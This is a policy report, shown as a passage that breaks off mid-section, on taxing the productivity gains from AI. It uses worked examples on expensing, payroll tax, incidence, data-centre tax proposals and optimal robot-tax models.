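# Taxing the productivity gains of AI: how such taxes would work, what they could redistribute, and what stands in their way

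## What the gains from automation are and where a tax could reach them

Taxes on the productivity gains of AI would take part of what firms and their owners gain when software does work that employees used to do, and pass it to the public. Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* lists taxes on computing power, on the energy that AI models consume and on the windfall profits of AI companies. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) describes a bill, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders in July 2026, that would require the biggest AI companies to give half their shares to a public fund.

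Taxes on AI also differ in their aims. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) starts from the costs that AI shifts onto others, such as environmental pressure on local communities and the displacement of workers and artists. A tax aimed at these costs should make AI companies and their customers pay for the harm. A tax can do that well but share out the gains from AI badly, or the reverse. Gordon and Patel complain that the debate turned to which tax to use before lawmakers had settled what they wanted it to achieve.

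A tax meant to share out the gains from AI has to give people who lose wages to automation, or the public at large, money that would otherwise go to the owners of AI and of the firms that use it. A legislature also has to adopt the tax, and companies have to pay it rather than avoid it. Whether a tax can meet these conditions depends heavily on where the gains go in the first place.

### How a productivity gain divides

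Productivity is real output per hour of work. As measured by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it grew by 2.2% a year in US businesses outside farming between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026. A firm that needs fewer hours for the same output has money left over, which can go to customers through lower prices, to the firm's owners as profit, to the supplier of the new technology, or to the remaining workers as higher pay.

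Suppose a US firm employs ten workers at $80,000 each, or $800,000 a year in wages. It also pays a 7.65% payroll tax on those wages, which helps fund public pensions and health insurance for older people. The tax adds $61,200, bringing the total cost of the workers to $861,200. If the firm replaces them with AI services at $200,000 a year, it saves $661,200 a year.

The workers had been paying another 7.65% out of their own wages. Together the two halves came to 15.3%, or $122,400 a year. That revenue disappears with the jobs, but some or all of it may return as the workers find new ones. If all ten find jobs at the old salary, the government loses nothing in payroll tax. If they find jobs at $50,000, it collects $76,500 and is $45,900 short, not counting any lost income tax. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research institute RAND, identifies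 re-employment as one of two factors that decide the effect on federal revenue. The other is whether firms charge monopoly prices for AI.

Pricing matters because the $861,200 the firm used to spend on labour now goes to somebody else, and who receives it depends on competition. The table shows the extreme cases.

| Market conditions | Customers gain | The firm's owners gain | The AI supplier receives |
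|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has little competition | $0 | $661,200 | $200,000 |
| Rival firms buy the same AI and compete on price | $661,200 | $0 | $200,000 |
| One AI supplier has no competitor | $0 | almost nothing | up to $861,200 |

Among competing firms, the first to automate can keep its old price and the saving for a while. Its competitors then buy the same service, one of them cuts its price to win customers, and the others have to follow. If the firm sells 10,000 units a year, the price can fall by about $66 a unit before the saving is gone. Where a patent, a licence or the trouble of switching keeps rivals out, nothing forces the price down and the saving stays with the owners. Real cases fall in between, since even a monopolist usually lowers its price somewhat when each unit costs less to make.

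The same reasoning applies to the market for AI itself. A supplier without competitors can raise its fee until the firm is nearly indifferent between the AI and the ten workers. If many suppliers sell equivalent models, the fee drops towards the cost of running them. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, also from RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) work through both cases for the whole US economy. If AI's owners have a monopoly, most of the wages that AI replaces become business profit. If AI is available near cost, AI-provided goods undercut many existing firms at little or no margin, and prices and profits both fall. A tax on profits would therefore raise a good deal in the monopoly case and very little in the other, despite the same job losses.

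The supplier may also be in another country. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* models an economy that imports its AI. Adoption cuts firms' costs, but it displaces some types of workers and lowers their wages in the jobs they move to, and the AI fees go abroad. Under certain conditions the displaced workers suffer a "double harm". Their real wages may fall when AI arrives at a low price, and they lose again when the supplier increases the price, because the higher fees raise costs for the firms that now depend on it.

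AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers do far better if AI is much better than people at the jobs it takes over. If the AI services had cost the example firm $850,000, it would still have switched to save $11,200, and ten people would have lost their jobs while customers gained next to nothing. At $200,000 the saving is large, and competition can turn it into lower prices, which displaced workers also benefit from as customers. The essay also stresses bottlenecks, which are tasks that machines cannot yet do and that hold back the rest of production. People who do those tasks become more valuable as everything around them gets cheaper, and this is the main way a gain turns into higher pay for the workers who remain. This happens only if employers compete for them, because a firm whose staff have nowhere else to go has little reason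 to share the saving.

### Labour share, tax base, incidence and rent

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers in wages and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners. When the example firm automates, $861,200 of labour income becomes profit and fees. Of that, only what the AI supplier pays its staff still counts towards the labour share. The labour share does not reflect lower prices, because they help wage earners and owners alike, so it is a poor guide to living standards.

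The labour share in American business outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the peak at 66.2%, in late 1960. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) puts pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy, and corporate profits at a record share.

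Most of the decline in the labour share happened before modern AI existed, and the share has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. A report on GDN Online attributes the long fall to weaker trade unions and well-paid manufacturing jobs moving overseas, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. The record low is therefore weak evidence about AI, though it may be evidence about workers' bargaining position.

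Forecasts of how AI will affect the labour share differ widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, models three paths to 2030. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and the labour share falls from 60% to 45% (the 60% is based on a different measure). In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, denies that AI will reduce the labour share or destroy the tax base, and warns that shifting taxes from labour to capital could slow AI adoption.

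A tax base is what a government taxes, such as wages, sales or profits. It could also be tokens, the small units of text or other data by which AI companies usually bill their customers. The US tax system relies on labour income and, to a lesser extent, on consumption, which the states tax through sales taxes and the federal government taxes only lightly. According to a Brookings paper by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labour; Wenger puts the share at about two thirds. Wages are a convenient base because employers already record them, but automation is harder to count. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, asks of the proposed robot taxes, "What counts as one robot?"

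Tax incidence is about who ends up bearing the cost of a tax, regardless of who sends the payment. Suppose the AI supplier must pay a new $20,000 tax for serving the example firm. If the firm has no alternative, the supplier can raise its fee from $200,000 to $220,000, and the firm bears the tax. If all the firm's rivals use the same AI, they face the same increase, so prices go up and customers bear the tax. But if the firm could switch to an untaxed substitute, perhaps an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, the supplier has to keep its fee at $200,000 and its shareholders lose the $20,000. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects much of the cost of taxes on chips, power and data centres to be passed along the supply chain, since each business that buys AI adds the extra cost to its own prices.

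The normal return is the smallest profit that makes an investment worthwhile, given its risk. Economic rent is any profit above that. If investors can earn 7% elsewhere at the same risk, the normal return on $1 million of servers is $70,000 a year. Servers that earn $250,000 then yield a rent of $180,000. A tax of half the rent takes $90,000 and leaves $160,000, so the investor still buys the servers. But a 30% tax on all profit would leave only $49,000 from a project that earns exactly $70,000, and the money would go elsewhere. Economists therefore tend to like taxes on rent, provided that tax authorities can tell rent from the normal return, which is difficult in practice.

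The example firm invested very little to get its $661,200 saving, so nearly all of it is rent at first. It stays rent only while something stops rivals from copying the change.

### From chips to consumers

The $200,000 that the firm pays each year for AI services goes to an AI company, which spends part of it on computing from data centre operators. Those operators buy chips and electricity. The remaining gain goes to the employer's shareholders or customers. A government could charge a tax at any of these points. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts the options for local, state and federal government into six families according to who would pay.

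| Link in the chain | Who pays | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data centre operators; chip importers and exporters | Computer equipment tax; AI chip tariff or export fee |
| Data centres | Operators, owners and investors; cloud providers | Taxes on sales and use, real property, electricity, emissions, gross receipts and cloud computing; water fee; facility fee; ineligibility for federal tax preferences; expansion of the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet access |
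| Data | AI model makers, platforms and data brokers | Data tax; surveillance data tax; data broker tax |
| AI companies and products | AI companies and enterprise users | AI revenue tax; token tax; digital services tax; surveillance advertising tax; digital goods sales tax; robot gross receipts tax; robotaxi tax; windfall profits tax; public ownership; AI personhood |
| Automation | Employers | Robot tax; labour-capital tax parity; layoff tax; displaced worker surcharge |
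| General tax reforms | Businesses, investors, wealthy individuals and heirs | Value-added tax; higher corporate income tax; higher capital gains tax; wealth tax and wealth transfer tax; repeal of a tax relief on gains from small-company shares |

Taxes on chips and data centres apply before anyone uses the AI. They are comparatively easy to collect because data centres are large and their electricity is metered, although Wamhoff and colleagues point out that utilities do not monitor power that a site generates for itself. These taxes also cannot distinguish between uses of AI. An operator pays the same electricity tax whether its computers replace ten workers or help a student with homework.

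Much of the current profit is nevertheless at this end of the chain. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the leading specialist AI companies, are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn large profits from AI infrastructure and from the products that distribute AI. For now, then, a tax on profits would raise little from the AI company that sold the example firm its services. A token tax or an AI revenue tax would apply to the $200,000 sale regardless of the seller's costs, so it could also fall on a company with no gain to share.

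The employer gets the $661,200 saving. If competition is weak, it appears in the firm's profits, which the ordinary corporate income tax already covers. Robot and layoff taxes would instead apply to the act of replacement, so the firm would owe them even if it had passed the whole saving to customers. To apply these taxes, someone has to establish that AI caused the job losses. Wamhoff and colleagues think this is fairly simple for a call centre that replaces its staff with chatbots, but much harder for a law firm that adopts AI tools and then hires fewer new associates without laying anyone off.

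Shareholders receive their part of the gains as dividends or through a higher share price. The price can rise years before the company earns a profit, because buyers pay for the profits they expect. US law does not tax that increase until the owner sells, which is why proposals include higher capital gains taxes, wealth taxes and public ownership.

Where competition has turned the saving into lower prices, neither the employer nor its shareholders have extra profit to tax. Customers have the money and will spend most of it on other things. A value-added tax, which sellers collect on nearly everything households buy, would apply to that spending, but it would apply equally to the spending of the ten people who lost their jobs. Ramzanali does not list consumers among those who would pay, though shops would probably add a value-added tax or a digital goods sales tax to their prices.

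## How tax law now treats workers and machines

The example firm used to spend $861,200 on its ten workers, including $61,200 in payroll tax, which employers owe on wages and on nothing else they buy. US law also lets a firm deduct the price of a machine long before the machine wears out, and deduct the interest on money borrowed to buy it. Together these rules can make automation profitable even when a machine does the job no more cheaply than a person before tax.

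### The after-tax cost of $100

A US corporation pays 21% tax on its profit, so each dollar it deducts saves it 21 cents. It deducts wages in the year it pays them. A machine that lasts five years still has most of its value after the first year, so the traditional rule, called depreciation, spreads the deduction over several years. Under expensing, the firm deducts the whole price at once. For a $100 machine, the deductions total $100 either way, but a tax saving is worth more today than in four years. The table assumes that the firm can earn 7% a year on money it keeps.

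| | $100 of wages | $100 of equipment, expensed | $100 of equipment, deducted over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's payroll tax | $7.65 | none | none |
| Corporate tax saved, in today's money | $22.61 | $21.00 | $18.43 |
| Cost to the firm after tax | $85.04 | $79.00 | $81.57 |

Suppose a machine could do the worker's job for $105. Without taxes, the firm would keep the worker, who earns $100. With expensing, the machine costs $82.95 after tax, $2.09 less than the worker, so the firm switches. The government loses $15.30 of payroll tax, counting both halves, as well as the income tax on the worker's pay. The same work also uses $5 more of the economy's resources.

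The $6.04 gap between the worker and the expensed machine comes entirely from payroll tax. Expensing only gives the machine the same deduction schedule as wages. The slower schedule would add $2.57 to the machine's cost, offsetting part of the payroll tax. Defenders of expensing regard that $2.57 as a penalty on investment, while opponents regard the slower schedule as accurate accounting.

A firm that rents AI by subscription deducts the fee immediately, as it would an electricity bill, so it gains nothing directly from expensing. The benefit goes to whoever owns the chips and servers, usually a data centre operator, and reaches the firm only if the operator charges less as a result.

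### How debt pushes the tax on capital below zero

Economists compare taxes on investment using the marginal effective tax rate, which is the share of a barely worthwhile project's lifetime return that goes to taxes. *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives the formula as (ρ − s)/ρ, where ρ is the pretax return a project must earn to attract funding and s is the after-tax return to savers.

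If a firm buys a $100 machine that wears out in a year and brings in $107, its pre-tax return is 7%. Expensing lets the firm deduct the full price immediately, which saves $21 in tax and cuts its own outlay to $79. A year later it pays 21% tax on the $107 and keeps $84.53, exactly 7% more than $79, so the effective tax rate is zero. The government has in effect paid 21% of the price and taken 21% of the proceeds. If the machine brought in $130, the government's share would exceed its contribution plus a 7% return, so the tax still falls on economic rent.

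If the firm borrows the $79 at 7%, it owes $5.53 in interest, and deducting that interest saves it $1.16 in tax. It can then break even on a machine that brings in only $105.53. The project earns 5.53%, the lender gets 7%, and the Treasury covers the difference. If the lender pays no tax on the interest, the formula gives (5.53 − 7)/5.53, or about −27%.

Official estimates are close to this. The figures below are for corporations and come from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The estimates also include the effects of inflation and of taxes on shareholders and lenders. The first two columns assume the usual funding mix, which is about one-third debt.

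| Investment | Before the 2025 tax law | After it | After it, shareholders' money only | After it, debt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | 9.3% | −21.2% |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.8% | 2.8% |

The rates fell because Congress restored full expensing. The 2017 tax law had allowed it from 2018 to 2022, then reduced the share of the cost that firms could deduct at once by 20 percentage points a year, to 40% in 2025 and nothing from 2027. The 2025 law, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made full expensing permanent. The Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff analyze tax bills for Congress, estimated at the time that the change would reduce revenue by $362.7 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2034.

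Congress also loosened a cap on interest deductions, which matters most to firms with a lot of equipment. A firm may deduct interest of up to 30% of its earnings. Starting in 2022, firms had to subtract depreciation from those earnings first, so a firm that earned $100 million and wrote off $60 million of machines could deduct at most $12 million of interest. The 2025 law ended that subtraction, so the same firm can now deduct up to $30 million.

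Even so, the effects on investment are likely to be modest. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the expensing changes cut the cost of using capital by 2.3% and should raise business investment by about 1.4%.

### Does the code cause too much automation?

The standard study of the question, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), predates the current AI boom. It measured the taxes on workers and machines, calculated what the rates should be, and simulated the change.

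"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" estimates that labour is taxed at 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the public benefits that people lose when they take a job. The estimate adds the 15.3% payroll tax to an average income tax of about 10%, and allows for benefits such as health insurance, which it assumes workers value at 65 cents on the dollar. The estimate for capital combines taxes on companies, shareholders and lenders with the depreciation and interest rules. It puts the tax on software and equipment at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 law. More generous depreciation explains about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

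Their model treats production as a long list of tasks, each of which firms give to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper after tax. A planner who needs a fixed amount of revenue should tax capital at the rate τₖ and labour at the rate τₗ, where:

τₖ/(1 − τₖ) = m/εₖ

τₗ/(1 − τₗ) = m/εₗ − w

The ε terms are elasticities, which measure how much the supply of capital or labour shrinks when its owner keeps less of the return. The term m reflects how much the government needs the money. The term w corrects for frictions in the labour market, such as the lasting loss of earnings that follows a lost job, which leave too few people employed even without taxes. The paper sets the elasticities at 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labour. Its results imply that m is about 0.24 and w about 0.11, which gives an optimal tax of 26.65% on capital and 18.22% on labour. With equal elasticities and no frictions,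 the two rates would be the same. The simulated reform therefore goes beyond equal treatment by taxing capital more heavily than labour.

In the model, replacing the tax rates of the 2010s with these optimal rates raises employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. The labour share in private business outside farming fell from 63% to 56% between 1980 and 2017, so on these estimates the tax code can account for only a small part of the decline.

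If a government cannot reform the main rates, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest an extra tax of 10.15% on machines in the tasks where people come closest to competing with them. They estimate that this would raise employment by 1.14% and the labour share by 1.93 percentage points, while lowering output by 0.10%. Output falls so little because firms automate until the next machine saves almost nothing, as with the $105 machine above. They call this "so-so automation", which displaces a worker and adds hardly any output. They also estimate that the capital tax cuts made between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost $162,851 for each job they created, while a cut in labour taxes of the same size would have cost $45,954 per job.

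Two economists published comments with the study, and both questioned its elasticity of capital. Lawrence Katz thought that capital's freedom to move abroad could push the elasticity above 1. Eric Zwick cited estimates between 6 and 14 from an earlier round of expensing. With an elasticity of 1, the first formula gives an optimal capital tax of about 19%, still well above the actual rate. An elasticity of 6 gives about 4%, and the bias against labour disappears. The study's figure comes from research on how savers respond to wealth taxes, and Zwick doubted that results for small groups of wealthy people carry over to a whole economy.

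Zwick also noted that when Congress introduced faster write-offs, firms that bought more equipment because of them paid more in total wages. Employment held steady or rose in the areas that benefited most, although one study found that firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. He saw a stronger case for blaming the loss of manufacturing jobs on trade and offshoring than on automation. Katz added that automation in France increased employment in industries exposed to foreign competition, so a country that discourages automation when others do not may lose the jobs anyway.

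A footnote in the study may matter more for AI than either comment. The case for discouraging automation assumes that a machine would do the next task to be automated only slightly more cheaply than workers. If firms are waiting for the technology and automate each task as soon as a model can do it, the saving may be large and the argument no longer holds. The example firm, whose AI cost less than a quarter as much as its workers, would have switched under any of the tax rules described here. For a firm whose AI services cost $850,000, the decision to switch would depend on tax treatment.

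The 2025 law has widened the gap between the tax rates on labour and on equipment and software. The rate on labour was 5.5 percentage points higher in 2000, and is now 22 to 24 points higher than the latest official rates for corporate equipment and software. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of estimates come from different models.

### What happens to public revenue

If $100 of income moves from workers taxed at 25.5% to owners of capital taxed at 10%, the government loses $15.50. Making up that loss would take another $155 of capital income. About three quarters of federal revenue comes from labour, so GDP could grow while revenue shrinks. The loss is smaller where the new income is economic rent (profit above a normal return), which expensing does not shelter from tax.

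In business outside farming, which is about three quarters of the economy, the labour share has fallen by three percentage points since 2017, to 53.0%. At these tax rates, a shift of that size costs roughly 0.35% of GDP a year in revenue. Some of the fall may be ordinary fluctuation.

Wamhoff and colleagues point out that jobs lost to AI are hard to count, because firms also cut staff over recessions, outsourcing, mergers and falling demand. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) collects evidence on what tended to happen to workers in earlier waves of displacement. A decade after mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. Places hit by Chinese imports in the 2000s generally regained their employment, but new entrants to those labour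 markets took nearly all the jobs. By one estimate, technological change accounts for almost half of the average fall in earnings after job loss. If AI follows this pattern, governments will recover only part of the payroll and income tax on displaced workers' old salaries, and slowly.

Models of the federal budget nonetheless show AI reducing the debt. The Congressional Budget Office expects the debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues add AI to that projection in four scenarios:

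| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer people in work | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | none | Everyone, in proportion to present income |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | none | Top fifth of earners |
| Jobs lost, new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Top fifth of earners |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

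In the first, debt in 30 years is 39 points of GDP lower than projected. About 30 of those points arise because federal spending grows more slowly than the economy. For example, pensions already being paid rise with prices rather than wages. Only 2 points come from higher revenue. Congress has usually let most spending keep pace with GDP, and if it did so again, much of the improvement would disappear.

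When the gains go to the top fifth, debt falls by 49 points, since that group pays an average of 25.9% of its income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households. The calculation assumes that the top fifth would pay the same average rate on its AI gains, which may overstate the revenue because gains on unsold shares go untaxed. The third scenario has the same debt path by assumption, because the calculation excludes the cost of supporting people without work.

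The last scenario, in which workers lose their jobs and the gains go to the top, is the closest to the fear behind most AI taxes. Gordon and Patel, reviewing the results in August 2026, report that debt falls by 39 to 49 points across the scenarios, and falls most in this one. The boost to growth is twice as large as in the others, yet debt falls by no more than 49 points because the tax system captures only a fraction of the new capital income. They write that debt would end up below its present share of GDP if the government taxed that income at ordinary rates. They conclude that Congress should tax capital income in general more effectively rather than create a special tax on AI.

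Forecasts over shorter periods also show growth outweighing the loss of wages, though by less once they include disruption. The think tank Third Way cites modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale in which AI cuts the annual deficit by 1.6% of GDP, or by 0.8% after allowing for effects on the labour market. *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) reports that economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve put the possible saving at $2.2 trillion by 2036 and warned that disruption from AI could cancel more than half of it. A Brookings working paper that modelled four scenarios found that GDP growth affects deficits far more than any other variable. A large shift from wages to capital with little extra growth would therefore be the worst case for the budget, but all the scenarios above assume faster growth.

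### Ending the tax breaks

A government can stop favouring machines without creating a new tax. The narrowest proposals withdraw expensing from data centres alone. Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S. 5054), introduced in July 2026, would deny expensing for any property in a data centre where AI accounts for at least 20% of use. Buildings with one of the top two grades of LEED, a green-building certificate, would still qualify for expensing.

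Senator Ron Wyden's plan, set out in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), would end expensing for all new data centres and add a new excise tax. It would also withdraw the tax relief for investing in them through Opportunity Zone funds, which put money into low-income areas, and the favourable treatment of rents paid to real estate investment trusts, which own property and largely avoid corporate tax by distributing their income. The proposal argues that these tax breaks are unnecessary because the largest cloud companies are spending roughly $700 billion on data centres this year and would build them without help. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who opposes blocking data centres, agrees that demand would get them built without subsidies, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

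Withdrawing expensing raises less than it seems to, because the Treasury gains only from collecting the same tax earlier. On a $100 server, the five-year schedule makes the firm pay $16.80 more tax in the first year and $4.20 less in each of the next four. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, starting at $6.9 billion in 2027. They expect it to lose revenue each year from 2034, when the remaining deductions on earlier projects outweigh the extra tax on new ones. The total falls to $18.2 billion if they allow for a slightly smaller economy. Their estimates range from $17.5 billion to about $46.5 billion, depending mostly on how many data centres pass the 20% test and how many get the green certificate.

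The three work for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours light taxation of investment, and they also object on principle. They argue that a neutral tax code lets every business recover its costs and then taxes the profit, and that corporate, capital gains and property taxes will already collect a share of any exceptional returns to AI. They add that singling out data centres draws arbitrary lines and may send investment abroad. Elsewhere, the Tax Foundation stresses that firms already deduct wages and utility bills at once, so expensing only extends the same treatment to machines. Its 15 case studies (Tax Foundation, 2026) show how quicker deductions can make a marginal project viable. That helps explain the worry about lost investment, though if the Senate staff are right about demand, few AI data centres are marginal at present.

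Wamhoff and colleagues, of the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, had argued the opposite three days earlier. They compare a $500,000 machine with a worker paid $500,000 over ten years. The firm deducts the full price of the machine in the first year, which saves it $105,000 in tax, but deducts the worker's pay over ten years, which saves it $10,500 a year. They would rather have firms deduct a machine gradually as it wears out, and say one way to move toward that is to repeal full expensing for every company and return to the rules of 2017.

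Which side is right depends largely on how the firm pays for the machine. If it uses its own cash, it spends $500,000 and deducts $500,000 in the same year, just as it deducts wages in the year it pays them. If it borrows and repays over ten years, by the end of the first year it has repaid perhaps $50,000 and already saved $105,000 in tax, and it deducts the interest too. The institute's example assumes such a loan. The institute adds that many supporters of expensing also dislike combining it with nearly unlimited interest deductions and want a much tighter limit on those deductions. That limit would target the negative tax rates directly and leave expensing in place for firms that invest their own money.

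Payroll tax would remain under any of these changes. Ending expensing for everyone would raise the after-tax cost of the $100 machine from $79.00 to $81.57, and the worker would still cost $85.04. To close the rest of the gap, Congress would have to cut payroll tax and find other money for the programmes it funds.

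## Whether AI used in production should be taxed

Ending the tax breaks for machines would stop the government from encouraging automation, while a tax on the AI that firms use would discourage it. Economists are wary of such taxes because of a theorem that Diamond and Mirrlees proved in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (1971). Under the theorem, a government that wants to raise revenue and reduce inequality, but cannot set a separate lump-sum payment for each person, should tax what households earn and buy but not what firms buy from each other. The principle that taxes should not distort firms' choice of inputs is called production efficiency.

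### Why firms' inputs usually go untaxed

Suppose a firm can write a report for a client using $100 of labour or $80 of AI services. A 30% tax on AI raises the cost of using AI to $104, so the firm uses the worker, the client pays $100 and the government collects nothing. If the government instead puts a $20 tax on the finished report, the firm uses AI, the client still pays $100 and the government collects $20. The worker is free to do something else, and if the next job pays less, the government can use the $20 to top up the worker's pay.

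Households care about the prices they face, meaning what goods cost and what their work pays after tax, and the government can set those prices through taxes and subsidies. If a tax on inputs has led firms to produce less than they could with the same resources, the government could lower the price of something that households buy and none of them sells, such as electricity. Households would want slightly more of it, and firms could supply it without using more resources. Some people would gain and nobody would lose, so the original taxes cannot have been the best available. Under the best taxes, firms therefore produce as much as their resources allow. This requires all firms to face the same relative prices for their inputs, and a tax on sales between firms makes those prices differ.

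The theorem assumes that firms compete, take prices as given, and do not harm households directly, as a polluter does. It also assumes that there are no untaxed profits above the normal return, either because competition removes them or because the government takes them. Finally, it assumes that the government can tax or subsidise every good and every kind of work at a separate rate.

AI makes all of these assumptions less realistic. A dominant AI supplier may earn large economic rents that current taxes only partly capture, and layoffs may do harm that employers ignore. The last assumption fails everywhere, because a translator and a plumber who both earn $60,000 pay the same income tax, even if AI has halved the demand for translators and not changed the demand for plumbers. Most models that favour a robot tax rely on this failure.

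### Using a robot tax to narrow pay gaps

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) uses a model where robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government in the model wants to help routine workers, but it sees only what people earn.

Say a routine worker earns $20 an hour and works 40 hours, for $800 a week. An engineer on $50 an hour can earn $800 in 16 hours. If the government pays a large supplement to everyone who earns $800, some engineers will cut their hours to collect it, which limits how large the supplement can be. A robot tax helps because employers will pay a routine worker as much as it costs to use a robot for the same job. A 5% tax on robots would raise the routine wage to $21. It would also lower the engineer's wage, perhaps to $49, since engineers benefit from having more robots to work with. The engineer would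 then need just over 17 hours to match the routine worker's $840, so cutting hours to collect the supplement would be a little less attractive, and the government could increase it.

A small robot tax barely reduces output, so the best rate is above zero as long as routine workers still do some of the tasks. Once robots do all of them, the tax cannot raise anyone's wage and the best rate is zero.

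The tax is also temporary. People in the model choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it, so support for older routine workers does not affect what work they do. Generous support would, however, give young people a reason to enter routine work. Rebelo and colleagues calculate a best robot tax of 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the decade from 2028 and 0.6% in the decade from 2038. After that the rate is zero, because the workers who chose their occupation before the change have retired. They estimate that US law taxed robots at an effective 1.8% after the 2017 tax reform. They acknowledge that a government would find it hard to keep to the plan. Every later decade would have its own routine workers who could not change occupation, and renewing the tax to help them would always look attractive.

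Their reason for the tax differs from that of Bill Gates, who in 2017 proposed taxing robots to replace the tax revenue from lost jobs. In their model, automation raises total revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, use the same mechanism but calculate the rate from measured effects on wages, without a detailed model of how firms use robots. In slightly simplified notation, the best robot tax t is:

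t = ∫ τ(z) · [x(z)/R] · [ε₁/(1 + ε₂)] · g(z) dz

Here z is a worker's rank in the wage distribution, τ(z) the income tax rate on an extra dollar earned at that rank, x(z) earnings at that rank, and R total spending on robots. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ measure how hours worked respond to pay, with ε₁ excluding the effect of being richer or poorer and ε₂ including it. The term g(z) is the percentage by which the wage gap between neighbouring ranks widens when robot use increases by 1%.

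The formula comes from a thought experiment. The government raises the robot tax slightly, which narrows wage gaps, and adjusts the income tax so that people at every rank are as well off as before. Because wage gaps are smaller, the government can redistribute less through the income tax, which then discourages work less. People work more, and the government collects more income tax. The robot tax is at its best level when this extra revenue equals the loss from using fewer robots. Because everyone stays as well off as before, the calculation requires no view about how much inequality is acceptable. The formula gives a tax of zero if robots change all wages by the same percentage.

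Costinot and Werning took their wage effects from a study of US robots between 1990 and 2007, in which one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. Their April 2022 draft put the best tax on robots at 3.78% to 6.42%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports a range of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value for the published article, and quotes Werning's view that supporters of a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off." The rate may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then matters less for inequality. The formula also divides by spending on robots, so if AI became a much larger expense for firms than robots were, the same effect on wages would justify a lower rate.

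A 3.7% tax would make little difference to the example firm, which would pay $7,400 on its $200,000 of AI services and still save $653,800 a year. If the AI services cost $850,000, the firm would keep its ten workers, because the tax would be $31,450, more than the $11,200 it would save before tax by automating. A low tax therefore mainly deters the automation that adds least to output.

A robot tax may hardly be worth the trouble. In *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, Thuemmel (2023) finds that a government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them as they get cheaper, in both cases to narrow wage gaps. But he finds that most of the welfare gain comes from adjusting the income tax, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. Costinot and Werning add that large robot taxes can be justified when the income tax is far from optimal, but the gains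 are still minimal, and changing the income tax may achieve much more.

These calculations concern robots that replace routine workers, who are usually paid less than the people whose work robots complement. AI also replaces well-paid office work, which can reverse the result. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI competes more with cognitive workers and traditional machinery competes more with manual workers. At first the government redistributes from cognitive to manual workers. AI itself narrows the pay gap between them, so the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax machinery. A tax on AI becomes optimal only when AI has lowered cognitive pay so far that cognitive workers consider switching to manual jobs. The government should then also subsidise traditional machinery. The paper gives no rate or date,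 though Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka think the threshold could soon be reached. A universal basic income would not change these conclusions.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Another argument for slowing automation holds even without a wish to redistribute. A worker who loses a job may spend years unemployed or retraining before earning a good wage again. Banks rarely lend to the unemployed against future wages, so the worker's spending collapses in the meantime.

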